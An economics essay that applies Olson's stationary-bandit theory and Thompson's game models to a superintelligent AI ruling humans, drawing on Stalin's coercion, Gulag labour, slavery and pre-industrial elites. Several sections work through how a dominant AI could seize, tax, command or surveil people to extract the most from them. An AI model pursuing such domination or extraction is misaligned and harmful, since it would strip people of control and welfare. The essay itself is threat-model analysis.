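National governments are harder to compare than gangs. McGuire and Olson's model predicts that an autocrat taxes more heavily than a democratic majority. In *Political Regimes and the Extractive Capacity of Governments* (1998), the political scientist José Antonio Cheibub found no evidence that being a dictatorship or a democracy affects how much tax a government can raise.

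This counts against the model's simplest prediction, but not decisively. Modern democracies tax heavily to pay for pensions and health care, so a dictator could collect the same share of national income and keep much more of it for himself. Tax figures also leave out what rulers take in other ways, such as by holding down wages in state-owned factories, as the Soviet Union did. And many dictators may want to collect more but lack the officials to do it, or worry about a coup. A dominant AI would have neither problem, so it might tax more than a democracy does.

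Another objection is that most states in history have not had a single ruler. *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by the economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast, argues that they have been coalitions of powerful people, many of whom could start a war. These people keep the peace because each has privileges, such as a trading monopoly or control of some land, that fighting would put at risk. A king in such a coalition can't simply choose the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. He may have to grant a monopoly that makes the country poorer because the general who receives it would otherwise rebel.

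The Congolese army fits this description. After the peace agreement, the government absorbed former rebels into its forces, and many kept their old chains of command and used them to run private rackets. Treating such an army as a single bandit with a shared income would miss much of how it behaves.

This objection applies less to a single AI, which would have no generals to buy off, but it could matter for a united group of AIs. If they stayed united only because each received its own privileges, they might keep arrangements that reduced total output, and the people they taxed would bear part of the loss.

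## What does the theory predict for a superintelligent ruler?

Human rulers are a poor guide to how a dominant AI would behave, because most of them had someone to fear. Thompson reworked Olson's argument with an AI as the ruler. This AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own and know how to produce. Zinc stands for anything an AI might want from people, such as computer chips or political power.

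Thompson models four situations as games, in which each side chooses what serves it best, knowing how the other will respond. In the first, people can punish the AI. In the second, they can't punish it but can flee to a rival AI. In the third, there is no rival either, and in the fourth, the AI also has only one chance to take from them.

The paper has had little scrutiny. In November 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* linked to it as a serious attempt to model the danger, but added that no single paper should count as the final word. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version makes the same claims. The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal or received a detailed reply.

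### When people can punish the AI

Thompson starts with an AI that governments can still control. It can buy zinc or steal it, and stealing is more profitable if it goes unpunished. People then decide whether to punish the AI, and they do so only if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft.

Suppose the zinc is worth 50 units to its owners, and they would lose 20 units by punishing the AI for stealing it. They would punish a theft, so the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 60 units instead, they wouldn't punish the AI, so it steals the zinc.

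This result does not depend on the AI's goals. Thompson argues that any AI will try to get what it wants while giving up as little as possible, so a believable threat of punishment makes it better off buying than stealing. He suggests that economising may belong with self-preservation and resource-seeking among the subgoals that very different AIs would share.

Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime when eliminating it would take too many resources. If humans would lose 20 units by punishing an AI, it can take 19 without provoking a response. People who expected a hundred such thefts would have reason to punish the first one, but Thompson's game has only one round. He also models humanity as a single decision-maker that notices every theft.

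None of this helps people under a dominant AI, which by definition they can't punish. The game is a benchmark for the harder cases.

### When people can flee to a rival

Suppose the AI is now too strong for any government, but its neighbours are equally strong AIs, each controlling its own territory. People can move part of their zinc production to a neighbour's territory, and Thompson assumes that they will leave permanently if the local AI ever takes everything. The local AI can avoid this by skimming, which means taking a smaller amount every year.

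A patient AI skims. An impatient one takes everything in the first year and puts up with losing the people.

Thompson doesn't work out how much the AI can take, but his assumptions imply a limit. People stay only if they lose less by staying than by fleeing. If they would lose 50 units a year under a neighbouring ruler, the local AI can take almost 50. The limit therefore protects people less when the neighbour takes more.

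Thompson suggests that the neighbour might be gentler because it has little demand for zinc, is more benevolent, or is better at stealing. But an AI with little use for zinc also has little reason to admit refugees, let alone defend them against the AI they fled. A benevolent neighbour would help, but its goodwill would be protecting people, rather than Olson's logic. Flight is most promising when several greedy AIs want the same people and compete for them by taking less.

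Rival AIs might prefer not to compete. Suppose three AIs could together collect 40 units a year from people, and everyone would move at once to any AI that charged slightly less. If all three charge the same rate and share the people equally, each collects about 13 a year. An AI that undercuts the others collects almost 40 for one year, but then the others cut their rates too, until none collects anything. Undercutting therefore gains an AI nothing if its discount factor is at least two thirds. With only two AIs, one half is enough.

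Economists know from cartels of firms that patience makes collusion easier to sustain. This complicates Thompson's argument, which relies on patience to stop an AI from stealing, because patience also makes it easier for AIs to maintain a cartel against the people they tax. Thompson recognises that AIs might collude, and he treats those that do as a single ruler.

Even where people can escape the AI, they flee only after its first seizure. In Thompson's game, an impatient AI takes everything in the first year although people are free to leave. This conflicts with his conclusion that unrestrained predation requires enforcement, exit and patience all to fail at once. Leaving makes later years better, provided people survive the first one. They could move on after losing a stock of zinc, but they might not survive the loss of their food and power supply. They would also have to leave their mines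 and fields behind.

Precolonial West Africa gives another reason for doubt. Land was plentiful there, so people who could farm for themselves had little reason to work for others, which could have given workers a strong bargaining position. But power was unevenly spread, and according to Austin (2009), in *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions pre-colonial West-Africa, c. 1500-c. 1900*, the largest and most widespread market in any factor of production (land, labour or capital) was the market in slaves. Where workers could leave, powerful people often found it more profitable to stop them than to offer them better terms. An AI that could watch its borders could also choose to stop people from leaving instead of offering them better terms.

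### When people have nowhere to go

People may have no escape because the AIs collude, or because one of them is far stronger than the rest. This dominant-AI case is the closest to Olson's original argument. In Thompson's game, people then have no moves, and in each one-year period the AI trades with them, taxes them or steals from them.

If the AI seizes everything in the first year, it gets S that year. People then produce much less, because they expect to lose whatever they make or because the seizure destroyed their means of making it. From then on, the AI gets only s a year. If it taxes instead, it gets T every year. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. He also assumes trading would bring the AI less than any of these, so it never trades.

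To compare the two policies, the AI adds up the income from each over all future years. It multiplies next year's income by its discount factor δ, the following year's by δ², and so on:

Taxing: T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

Seizing: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good as seizing if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives:

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs

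Solving for δ then gives the condition for taxing:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose an AI could seize 100 units in the first year and 10 in each later year, or collect 40 a year in tax. If it taxes, it gives up 60 units in the first year and gains 30 in every later year. Taxing is worth at least as much as seizing when the discount factor δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 400 units and seizing at 190, so it taxes. At 0.5, the totals are 80 and 110, so it seizes.

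A threshold of 0.67 is easy to meet. The AI would fall below it only if it valued a unit next year at less than two thirds of a unit today, like a lender who refuses to lend at 50 per cent annual interest. Thompson expects an AI that can back itself up to be much more patient than that, so if the numbers are right, a dominant AI would tax humans rather than plunder them.

But Thompson assumes the ranking of the payoffs and does not estimate their size, and the threshold is sensitive to both:

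| First seizure (S) | Yearly tax (T) | Yearly take after seizure (s) | AI taxes if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 40 | 35 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 0.97 |

An AI that can collect 80 units a year without discouraging people from working needs hardly any patience to prefer taxing to seizure. People under it pay twice as much as in the first row. Their losses affect the threshold only through the AI's income, because the inequality includes only what the AI receives. People are therefore safest from seizure when the AI can tax them most heavily.

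Thompson defines taxation as leaving people just enough zinc that they still want to produce more, but he never derives how much that is. He would need to know how strongly people reduce their output as the tax rises, which is e in the earlier revenue formula. Without e, he can conclude only that a patient AI would tax people, and the tax T could be a third of what they produce or nearly all of it.

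The fourth row describes an AI that could keep the mines running after a seizure, perhaps with its own machines. It loses little by driving people out of production, so it prefers to tax only if it is very patient. If s is as large as T, no amount of patience is enough. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* raises this possibility by pointing out that people's labour isn't necessarily worth more than the land they live on. Thompson expects the AI to leave zinc production to people because it has better uses for its own computing power.

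In the last row, the first seizure is 25 times as large as the yearly tax, because an AI that took everything would get people's land, buildings and the metal in every machine as well as one year's output. A patient AI might still meet the threshold of 0.97, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 3 per cent. However, a clever AI could first take whatever people can produce without, such as their savings and the metal in disused buildings, and then tax their work. This isn't possible in Thompson's game, where the AI must pick one policy. People who had just lost their savings might work less for fear of losing the rest, but the AI could limit this effect by not seizing their tools or wages.

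He also assumes that people never recover from a seizure. If they instead rebuilt after one bad year, the AI could seize 100 units, collect 10 the next year, and then seize 100 again. That averages 55 a year, which beats a tax of 40 however patient the AI is. If people need three bad years to rebuild, taxing is better only when δ is at least about 0.81. People who expected another seizure might not want to rebuild, but those who have to produce to eat can't stop altogether. A sufficiently patient AI could also wait for a generation that had never experienced a seizure. So patience favours taxation only if the AI also expects plunder to do lasting damage.

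Thompson adds that the AI might profit from committing to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, since this could encourage people to invest. A king can make such a promise believable by giving other people the power to punish him for breaking it, but an AI that did the same would no longer be dominant. If it kept the power to break its promise, people could trust it only as long as keeping the promise remained more profitable, so the inequality would have to hold every year.

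### When the AI has one chance to take

In the last game, Thompson imagines many superhuman AIs with weak claims to the same zinc, so none can count on collecting anything in later years. Olson's reason for restraint no longer applies, because whatever one AI leaves behind will benefit another.

People have one advantage here. They decide how much zinc to produce before the AI arrives, and it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist.

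Suppose people can produce either a large stock for sale or just enough for their own use. The AI would gain 100 units by stealing the large stock, 50 by buying it, 30 by ignoring people and doing something else, and 10 by stealing from people who produce only for themselves. If people produce the large stock, the AI steals it. People foresee this and produce only what they need, so the AI ignores them because it gains more that way than by robbing them.

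The AI can do better by paying people in advance for zinc that they produce and hand over later. Because it has to wait for its 50 units, it multiplies their value by a discount factor, β. It pays if 50β is at least 30, so β must be at least 0.6. People deliver the promised zinc because otherwise the AI takes what little they have.

The payoffs Thompson assigns seem inconsistent with his claim that human welfare worsens with each protection he removes. People who sell on credit receive the full benefit of trade, as much as people who can punish the AI and more than people who pay it taxes.

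The ranking of the AI's payoffs has also changed. The AI that ruled alone did better by robbing people who had already cut their output than by trading with anyone. In this game, trade is worth more to the AI than robbing people who have little. Thompson argues that theft uses energy and computing power that the AI could better spend elsewhere. That is reasonable, but theft would also use those resources for an AI that ruled alone. If the earlier ranking held in this game, the AI would take people's small stocks and never offer them credit.

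### Caravans and credit in west central Africa

Thompson borrowed this game from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which examined trade around the Upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers in the later nineteenth century, before colonial governments controlled the area. Villages there supplied ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Caravans, most often of 70 or 80 people, carried these goods towards the coast for export.

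The caravans could easily rob the villages. Villagers could get guns only from the caravans, which rarely sold them any. Most villages had no defences, and a caravan could plunder one and escape towards the coast before anyone organised a pursuit. Villagers could refuse to trade with a violent caravan afterwards, but this wouldn't stop it from robbing them again.

Yet trade flourished, and by the end of the century the remote interior's legal exports through Angola alone came to almost $4 million a year. Leeson attributes this to villagers keeping little on hand worth stealing. They left the rubber in the forest and the tusks on the elephants until a caravan had paid for them. The traders then waited months or even years for delivery. One of them complained that a trader "sees himself forced to give credits".

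Each village had its own reason to keep its stocks low, since full storehouses attracted robbers, so the villagers didn't need to organise a strike. Once a caravan had lent to a village, it also wanted the villagers alive and able to work off the debt. Traders sometimes attacked other caravans that had wronged them in business, and Leeson takes this as a sign that they protected their investments.

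Some villages held their wealth in cattle or slaves, which they couldn't leave in the forest. Impatient caravans plundered them, while more patient ones still preferred to trade. The headmen of these villages demanded tribute from caravans before trading with them. Leeson interprets this as a charge on peaceful traders that helped to cover the losses from violent ones. Suppose that trade on credit is worth 45 units to a caravan today and plunder is worth 35. The village can then charge the caravan up to 10 units before plunder becomes the better choice. The weaker side could tax the stronger here because it offered something the caravan couldn't take by force.

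Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders, so the villagers' reasons for their habits are largely missing. He notes that reports of credit were rare before the 1840s and became common as Angola abolished first the slave trade and later slavery, and ivory, rubber and wax grew more important. He takes this as support for his theory, because captives can't be left unharvested. But most of the travellers he relies on came in the second half of the century, so reports of credit may have become more common partly because more of these travellers were there to write them.

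The exception for captives matters more for AI than the rule does. Credit did little to protect villagers from caravans that wanted to capture them. People could likewise refuse to mine zinc for a superintelligence, but they could not withhold the land above it, the metal in their houses or their own bodies. The superintelligence might not need people to do the mining, either.

Withholding also works only if the stronger side can't force people to work. The caravans moved on, so the traders couldn't supervise villagers tapping rubber. Where they could supervise people, they did force them to work, and slaves often carried the caravans' goods. A dominant AI could stay and supervise. Suppose that buying on credit is worth 45 units to it today, while forced labour would yield 100. It would choose forced labour as long as guarding people took less than 55 of those units. Thompson lets the AI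 steal what people have made but not threaten those who refuse to make anything. If it could threaten them, the game might end very differently.

An advance payment also has to be something the AI can't take back. The caravans paid largely in alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which the villagers soon used up. A power station would be a less secure payment because the AI could later seize it.

Another AI might also steal the zinc just before delivery, since many AIs in Thompson's story want it. Leeson thought this kind of theft was unlikely among caravans, partly because an outsider would have to know when a village had its goods ready, but a superintelligence with good sensors could find that out.

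If there were only one AI, it could dictate the price. Leeson writes that a caravan with a monopoly could have paid villagers barely more than they would get by producing only for themselves. Competition apparently protected some of them, since one traveller complained that the people he met already had plenty of cloth and asked more than he could afford. Thompson's credit game nevertheless gives people the full benefit of trade, without modelling how they would bargain for it.

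In Thompson's game, an AI that isn't patient enough to offer credit ignores people, who then live poorly but unharmed. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues instead that an AI truly indifferent to humanity, and to sentient life in general, would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. Being ignored is safe only if the AI's other projects leave people enough land, energy and breathable air.

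### Would an AI avoid becoming dominant?

Thompson asks what an AI would do once it was too strong to stop. Gans (2017) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that some AIs might choose not to become that strong.

Gans begins with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without any loss. If an AI is the strongest agent and always has a use for more resources, it takes them all. Olson's bandit holds back because plunder would reduce his future income, but the jungle has a fixed stock of resources and no future production, so the AI has no such reason for restraint.

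But an AI built to make paperclips would start out weak and would need to spend resources to gain power. Gans assumes that the AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

The paperclip AI then has the same problem as its human makers. If it switched on an AI built to accumulate power, that AI would soon become stronger than it and take its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. So it never does. It can still create AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, since these have no power to seize anything, but it has to get its materials through voluntary trade. Gans concludes that the existence of a paperclip AI can't leave people worse off.

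Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could keep a new AI under control by giving it the goal of seizing resources and handing them over. The new AI could never be certain that it had handed over enough or that nobody would need it again, so it might keep gathering power instead of switching itself off. It would be as hard to control as any other powerful AI.

Gans admits that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. The AI would then have no separate successor to fear, and its incentive to take everything would return. He says he can't settle in his paper whether such self-improvement is possible, and that he isn't calling for complacency.

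Another weakness is that Gans assumes an AI that understood the danger would refuse to create something stronger than itself, yet people who understand the same danger keep building more powerful AIs. An AI might be wiser than they are, or it might face rivals who would go ahead if it didn't. People could also build a power-accumulating AI themselves, without a paperclip AI doing it for them.

A different reason for restraint is reputation. An AI that expected to meet other powerful minds one day might spare people to show that it treats weaker parties fairly. But those minds would have to learn how it had treated people and care about it, and a dominant AI has nobody of comparable power on Earth to impress.

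Thompson and Gans both assume that the AI correctly predicts how others will react to it. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) questions whether the usual way of building AI would produce such a system. Most AI research develops agents that treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. Once people deploy such an agent, the world changes in response to it, and what the agent learned in training no longer holds. The paper concludes that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to cooperate.

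Thompson's inequality shows how much an AI could lose by such a mistake. An AI that expected people to keep producing as before would think it could seize 100 units every year, so it would choose seizure over a tax of 40 however patient it was. A superintelligence would presumably notice its mistake when the second year brought in only 10. But if Thompson is right that people's output never recovers from a seizure, it would then be too late to switch to taxing them.

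## Would people be left comfortable or at subsistence?

An AI patient enough to tax people for ever could still leave them with very little. How much they kept would depend on how well it could monitor and coerce them. In *Power and Prosperity* (2000), Olson repeated that a stationary bandit holds back because heavy taxes discourage work. But he also described how Joseph Stalin took an enormous share of what his subjects produced and still kept them working hard, without using an ordinary percentage tax to do it.

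### Three ways to take from one worker

A hypothetical worker produces 10 sacks of grain for each unit of effort. The first units are easy, but each is harder than the last. If L is his effort, the total burden is L²/2, measured in the sacks of grain that would make up for it. If nobody takes his grain, he works until the added burden of another unit equals the 10 sacks it yields, which happens when L is 10. He produces 100 sacks at a burden of 50, so he is 50 sacks better off than if he had stayed idle.

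Suppose a ruler takes a share t of whatever the worker produces. The worker now earns 10(1 − t) sacks per unit of effort and reduces his effort, L, to 10(1 − t). The ruler collects 100t(1 − t) sacks, which peaks at 25 when the tax is 50 per cent. At that rate, the worker produces 50 sacks and keeps 25.

A lump-sum charge brings in more. Because the worker owes the same amount however much he works, he keeps every extra sack he grows and produces 100 again. The ruler can charge him up to 50, at which point the 50 sacks he keeps only just make up for his effort and he doesn't mind whether he works or stays idle.

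A third ruler can watch the worker and force him to work. This ruler demands the same 10 units of effort, gives the worker 20 sacks, which is subsistence, and takes 80.

| Method | Output | Ruler takes | Worker keeps | Worker's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 per cent tax | 50 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Lump-sum charge | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Command | 100 | 80 | 20 | −30 |

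The worker eats twice as much under the lump-sum charge as under the tax, but he is worse off because he works twice as hard. Anyone who judged the two rulers by how much food they left people would wrongly prefer the one who imposes the lump-sum charge.

The third ruler has to pay for guards out of his 80 sacks. He still keeps more than a lump-sum charge would bring him if the guards cost less than 30 sacks, and more than the tax would if they cost less than 55. He also has no reason to stop the man at 10 units of effort, since he doesn't feel the man's tiredness. At 12 units he would take 100 sacks, if the man could keep that up on the same food.

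A ruler can collect a percentage tax by observing only the harvest, but to set the best lump-sum charge he must know what each person could produce. A second worker, who makes 8 sacks per unit of effort, would produce 64 sacks at a burden of 32 if left alone, so he would sooner stay idle than pay more than 32. If the ruler can't tell the two men apart, he has to charge them the same. A charge of 50 raises 50, because the weaker man stops working, while a charge of 32 raises 64. The ruler therefore charges 32. If he could recognise each man's ability, he would collect 82 from the pair, and the abler man would be 18 sacks worse off.

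A ruler can also compel people without posting a guard in every field. The lump-sum charge stops at 50 sacks because the worker could live some other way, perhaps by foraging in the forest. If the ruler owns the forest too, and nobody eats without paying him, the worker will hand over up to 80 sacks to keep the 20 he needs to survive.

### Stalin's wages

Stalin's state owned the land and nearly all the capital, so it could set the terms on which almost everybody worked. According to David Gordon's summary of Olson in *New Light on Socialism* (The Mises Review, 2000), people worked their main hours for little more than subsistence, and the state kept the rest of what they produced. But it put little or no tax on bonuses and extra work. In the example above, the ruler would require the worker to deliver 70 sacks, pay him 20 in return, and let him keep everything he grew beyond the 70. The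 worker would still supply 10 units of effort and would end up with 50 sacks. The ruler would also get 50, twice the most that a percentage tax could raise.

The state also paid skilled workers almost the same basic wage as unskilled ones. Olson saw this as a much higher hidden tax on abler people, who would still take the better jobs for a tiny premium because those jobs let them earn more in bonuses. This was a rough solution to the problem of the two workers, since officials who couldn't measure a person's ability could still see what job he held.

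In Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is Now Online*, David Henderson gives two reasons why people worked hard under this system. Low basic pay made them poor, and poor people take less free time. The low tax on additional earnings then made extra work worth doing. Farms had a similar arrangement, in which peasants made fixed deliveries to the state and could put their remaining effort into small private plots. The Future of Freedom Foundation's *Power and Prosperity*, another review of the book, points out that the bonuses came with physical threats.

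In a review of *Power and Prosperity*, the economist Robert Higgs called Olson's Soviet chapters "astonishingly ill-informed". He complained that Olson treated familiar facts about bonuses and private plots almost as news, and argued that the Soviet economy had never been a success that needed explaining. Higgs belongs to a tradition which holds that planners without market prices can't know what anything is worth. That may be true, but it is an objection to how the state used its resources, and a ruler can waste most of what he takes while still being very good at taking it.

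Evidence available since the Soviet collapse fits part of Olson's account. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, surveyed research in the archives of Stalin's state and concluded that he tried to maximise the gap between what the country produced and what its people consumed. Real national output doubled between 1928 and 1937, while real investment quadrupled. In an earlier draft, *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism* (2004), they reported that Stalin moved nearly 30 per cent of national output out of private consumption over those years.

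Stalin still watched consumption closely. When productivity fell in a city, he took it as a sign that workers there had less to buy than the year before, and he personally ordered more consumer goods to be sent. Gregory and Harrison explain this with a model in which workers put in full effort only for a wage they consider fair. Suppose they produce 100 units if the state pays them 50 in total, which leaves the state with 50. At 40 they turn up late and produce 96, leaving 56. At 30 they produce 78, leaving 48, and at 20 they strike, leaving nothing. The state does best by paying 40, and it loses more by paying ten too little than by paying ten too much. On this reading, Stalin cut investment in 1933 and 1937 because he had come too close to the point where workers would slow down or rebel. However, Gregory and Harrison had no measurements of how workers responded to pay and inferred the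 pattern from Stalin's worries.

Untaxed bonuses also had a drawback that Olson's account leaves out. In the 1930s, the Stakhanovite campaign celebrated workers who far exceeded their targets and let them earn steeply rising rates for extra output. The archives suggest that Stalin dropped the campaign partly because other workers saw what these workers earned and began to expect more.

Stalin didn't always put revenue first either. Gregory (2004), in *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, compared the stationary bandit with three other models of the Soviet dictator, including a "selfish dictator" who gives up economic performance to buy loyalty. One test examined how the leadership distributed motor vehicles, then the scarcest capital goods in the country, from its own reserve in 1932 and 1933. Support from a political patron, rather than the economic case for a request, helped explain who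 got them.

### Below subsistence

Stalin took so much from the countryside that people there were left with too little to survive. He forced peasants into collective farms from late 1929, which gave Moscow control over how much land they sowed and what share of the crop they delivered, but not over how much the land produced. Yields collapsed while the state's share rose, and bad weather and planning errors made things worse. The farmers' animals died first, and then the farmers began to die too. Officials severely punished people for taking grain from their own fields, and sometimes put them to death. Between 5.5 and 6.5 million people died in the famine of 1932–33.

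This is hard to reconcile with a bandit who protects his tax base. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, whose work Gregory and Harrison summarise, found that the leadership didn't plan the famine and later tried to limit the effects of its own mistakes. If so, Stalin misjudged how much he could take, and an AI with better information might not do the same.

But during the famine the state deliberately gave food to people who could still work in the fields and denied it to those already in hospital from hunger. Another famine followed a poor harvest in 1946, and the state decided who would go without food, although the economist Michael Ellman argued that the country had enough to keep everyone alive. Better information would have helped Stalin avoid the shortage, but it could also have helped him choose more precisely whom to feed.

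### Why Stalin's coercion paid so badly

The table makes command look far more profitable than any tax. Stalin tried it on a very large scale. A law of June 1940 made it a crime to miss twenty minutes of work without permission, and idling on the job counted as absence. Offenders faced up to six months of corrective labour at their own jobs, with a quarter of their pay withheld. From 1940 to the middle of 1955, Soviet courts handed down 35.8 million sentences for crimes of all kinds, some of them to repeat offenders, in a country of roughly 100 million adults. The Gulag labour camps held about 2.5 million prisoners when Stalin died in 1953.

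By then the camps' own officials had concluded that the camps produced no surplus. Prisoners worked far less productively than free workers, and in 1950 the camps employed one guard for every ten prisoners. If a prisoner missed his quota, the camp cut his rations, which left him too weak to meet it. Early release was one of the few rewards that made prisoners work hard, but it meant losing the best workers first. The camps increasingly paid civilian wages. Within three months of Stalin's death, the security chief Lavrenty Beria released 1.5 million prisoners under a plan that officials had drawn up five years earlier.

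Outside the camps, officials couldn't see how hard anyone was working. They could check whether a man was in the factory, but a broken-down bus could make dozens of diligent workers late and therefore criminals, while others escaped punishment because managers and workmates covered for them. In 1947, eight industrial ministries recorded almost a third of a million cases of people leaving their jobs without permission. Fewer than 55,000 of these, or about 16 per cent, led to a conviction.

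A threat makes people work only if working makes them safer:

Incentive to work = (chance of punishment if idle − chance if diligent) × penalty

Suppose an idle worker faces a 16 per cent chance of punishment, and a diligent one still faces 10 per cent because the police also arrest the innocent. A penalty that the worker would give up 100 sacks to avoid gives him an incentive to work worth only 6 sacks. If the two chances were equal, even a death sentence would give him no reason to work.

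Economists disagree about whether Stalin's coercion produced a net economic gain. Marcus Miller and Jennifer Smith, writing for VoxEU, argue that the Gulag was useful to him mainly as a threat. In their model, harsher camps make people outside them willing to work for less, so the state can pay just enough to stop them from shirking. They estimate that the state imprisoned about 0.5% of the labour force each year. Gregory and Harrison accept this logic but doubt that the coercion produced a net gain. They argue that the threat lost much of its force because the state imprisoned so many innocent people and missed so many shirkers, and that workers spent effort protecting one another. They suspect that the economy did better once Stalin's successors relaxed the coercion. Miller and Smith agree that random terror made no economic sense.

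### How much elites took before industry

Stalin's rule was an extreme case, and earlier elites had far weaker administrations. In *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (2011), Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated how close the elites of 28 societies came to taking everything above subsistence. They began with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has it all. Inequality can't go that far in a poor society, because the rest of the population would starve. In a village that harvests 100 sacks of grain and needs 60 to survive, a tiny elite could take at most the other 40, which would give a Gini of 0.40. If the actual Gini were 0.30, the elite would have achieved three quarters of the possible inequality. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson call this fraction the extraction ratio.

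The ratio averaged roughly three quarters across the societies studied. In a few, including Mughal India in 1750 and colonial Mexico in 1790, it was at or slightly above the theoretical limit, which suggests that the income data are rough or that some people fell below subsistence. Modern countries can be just as unequal but have much lower ratios, because their average incomes are far above subsistence.

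These figures cover everyone at the top, including landlords and merchants, so they don't show what a single ruler collected. They also come from tables that give one average income for each of a handful of social classes, so they miss differences within a class. Still, these elites left most people with little more than they needed to live, even though most of the elites had to worry about revolts and rivals and had no good way to count what a farmer grew.

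Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Zvika Neeman (2017), in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*, argue that how much a ruler took depended partly on how well the ruler could judge a harvest from a distance. Ancient Egypt's farming relied on one annual flood, and officials measured its height. After a good flood, they knew that a village with little grain to deliver was lazy or lying. In northern Mesopotamia, farmers relied on rain, which varied from place to place, so an official who received little grain couldn't tell whether the farmer or the weather was to blame.

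In Mayshar, Moav and Neeman's model, a ruler who knows the growing conditions can threaten to remove any farmer who fails in a good year. Honest farmers are rarely removed by mistake, so the threat works well and he needs to pay them little. If he is badly informed, the same threat would keep ruining farmers who had bad luck, so he does better to let them stay on the land and reward them with a larger share of the crop. Stalin's courts failed to overcome this lack of information, but the Nile partly solved it for Egypt's rulers. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman use the model to explain why Egypt had a strong central state and few independent landowners. However, the comparison involves only a few civilisations, and the Nile may also have helped the Egyptian state in other ways, since soldiers could travel along it by boat.

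### Work that force can't buy

Slave-owners had more power over individual workers than most kings did, but even they sometimes paid their slaves. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) explains this by separating effort from care. Pain can make a man dig faster, and an overseer can easily see whether he is digging. But a frightened and resentful man is bad at work that needs attention, and he has many chances to ruin a vine or a tool without being caught. So owners drove gangs of slaves in mines and on plantations, where effort mattered most, and tended to offer rewards to craftsmen and others whose carelessness could be expensive.

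The largest reward an owner could offer a slave was freedom. In Ronald Findlay's model, from *Slavery, Incentives, and Manumission* (1975), an owner can get more work from a slave by supervising him more closely or by letting him keep part of what he earns. The slave saves these earnings until he can buy his freedom. An owner who cares only about profit may agree to the sale, because the slave works harder for years and then pays enough to replace himself.

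Evidence from the Gulag partly supports Fenoaltea's distinction. Prisoners finished the White Sea–Baltic Canal on time and within budget, which encouraged the authorities to expect a great deal from forced labour, but serious construction flaws later became apparent. The guards had been able to see whether men were digging, but apparently not whether they were building properly. Other evidence from the camps fits less well. Most prisoners worked in mining, forestry and construction, the heavy work that should suit force best, and the camps still lost money. Output per prisoner in the Far Eastern gold mines fell sharply after early hopes of huge profits. Hunger and the cost of guards seem to have cancelled out any gains from force.

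How people fared under a dominant AI might therefore depend on what it wanted from them. It could easily force people to carry ore, but it would have more reason to keep them willing if it wanted their judgement or their care with delicate equipment.

### Olson's rancher and Thompson's slave-owner

Thompson finds slavery less alarming than one might expect, because an AI that enslaved people would own their output and so would lose by damaging them. He argues that a patient AI would provide food, health care and education whenever these increased what it could extract in the long run. Torture generally reduces output, so self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

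The more completely an AI owns people's output, the more it gains from healing them, which strengthens the argument about health care. Suppose an injured worker can't produce anything until he has a treatment that costs 200 sacks. An AI that takes 80 sacks a year from him recovers the cost in two and a half years, while one that takes only 25 a year in tax needs eight. A dominant AI would also have less reason than a human tyrant to fear educating people. The dictator in Park's model worries that educated citizens will rise against him, but nobody can remove a dominant AI.

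However, the AI would lose money by treating the injured man if he had only two working years left, because the treatment would return just 160 sacks. It would treat people only when their future work covered the expense, and the education it gave them might be a month's training on one machine. The word "gratuitous" also matters, because whipping a careless goldsmith may be gratuitous in Thompson's sense, but a miner's owner profits from whipping him if it makes him dig faster.

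Thompson also writes as if slavery and taxation were much the same, since in both the AI leaves people enough to stay productive. But they are very different in the worked example, where the taxed worker keeps 25 sacks and chooses how hard to work, while the commanded worker gets 20 and works twice as hard. Both stay productive, but only the taxed worker is better off than he would be if he did nothing.

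Olson's comparison between a settled bandit and a rancher has the same weakness. Olson began his 1993 article with a village monarchist who said that a king owns his country and so repairs it, as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. The example of a rancher who waters and protects his cattle makes a similar point, and it came from Olson's experience. Hinich and Munger (2004) report in *Mancur Lloyd Olson (1932–1998)* that he was born on a ranch in North Dakota. In the longer version of the passage they quote, the bandit supplies public goods while also extracting "the largest possible net surplus for himself".

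But cattle gain just as much weight when the rancher plans to keep all the beef, so he needs to give them only enough feed to grow, not a share of what they produce. Olson's taxpayers work less when the ruler takes more, so the rancher analogy fits command much better than taxation. It gives good reason to expect that people would be fed and protected, but no reason to think they would have anything to spare.

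### What near-perfect surveillance would change

Many of the limits on human rulers described in this section came from ignorance. Tax collectors couldn't tell an able farmer from a weak one, and Stalin's courts couldn't tell a shirker from a man whose bus had broken down. An AI that could monitor everyone's work in detail would lose much of its reason to leave people more than they needed.

The AI could start by charging each person a separate lump sum. With the two workers described earlier, this would raise its income from 64 sacks to 82, and the abler man would lose all the advantage his hidden ability had given him. Neither man would need a guard, and each would work as hard as a free person without being any better off for it.

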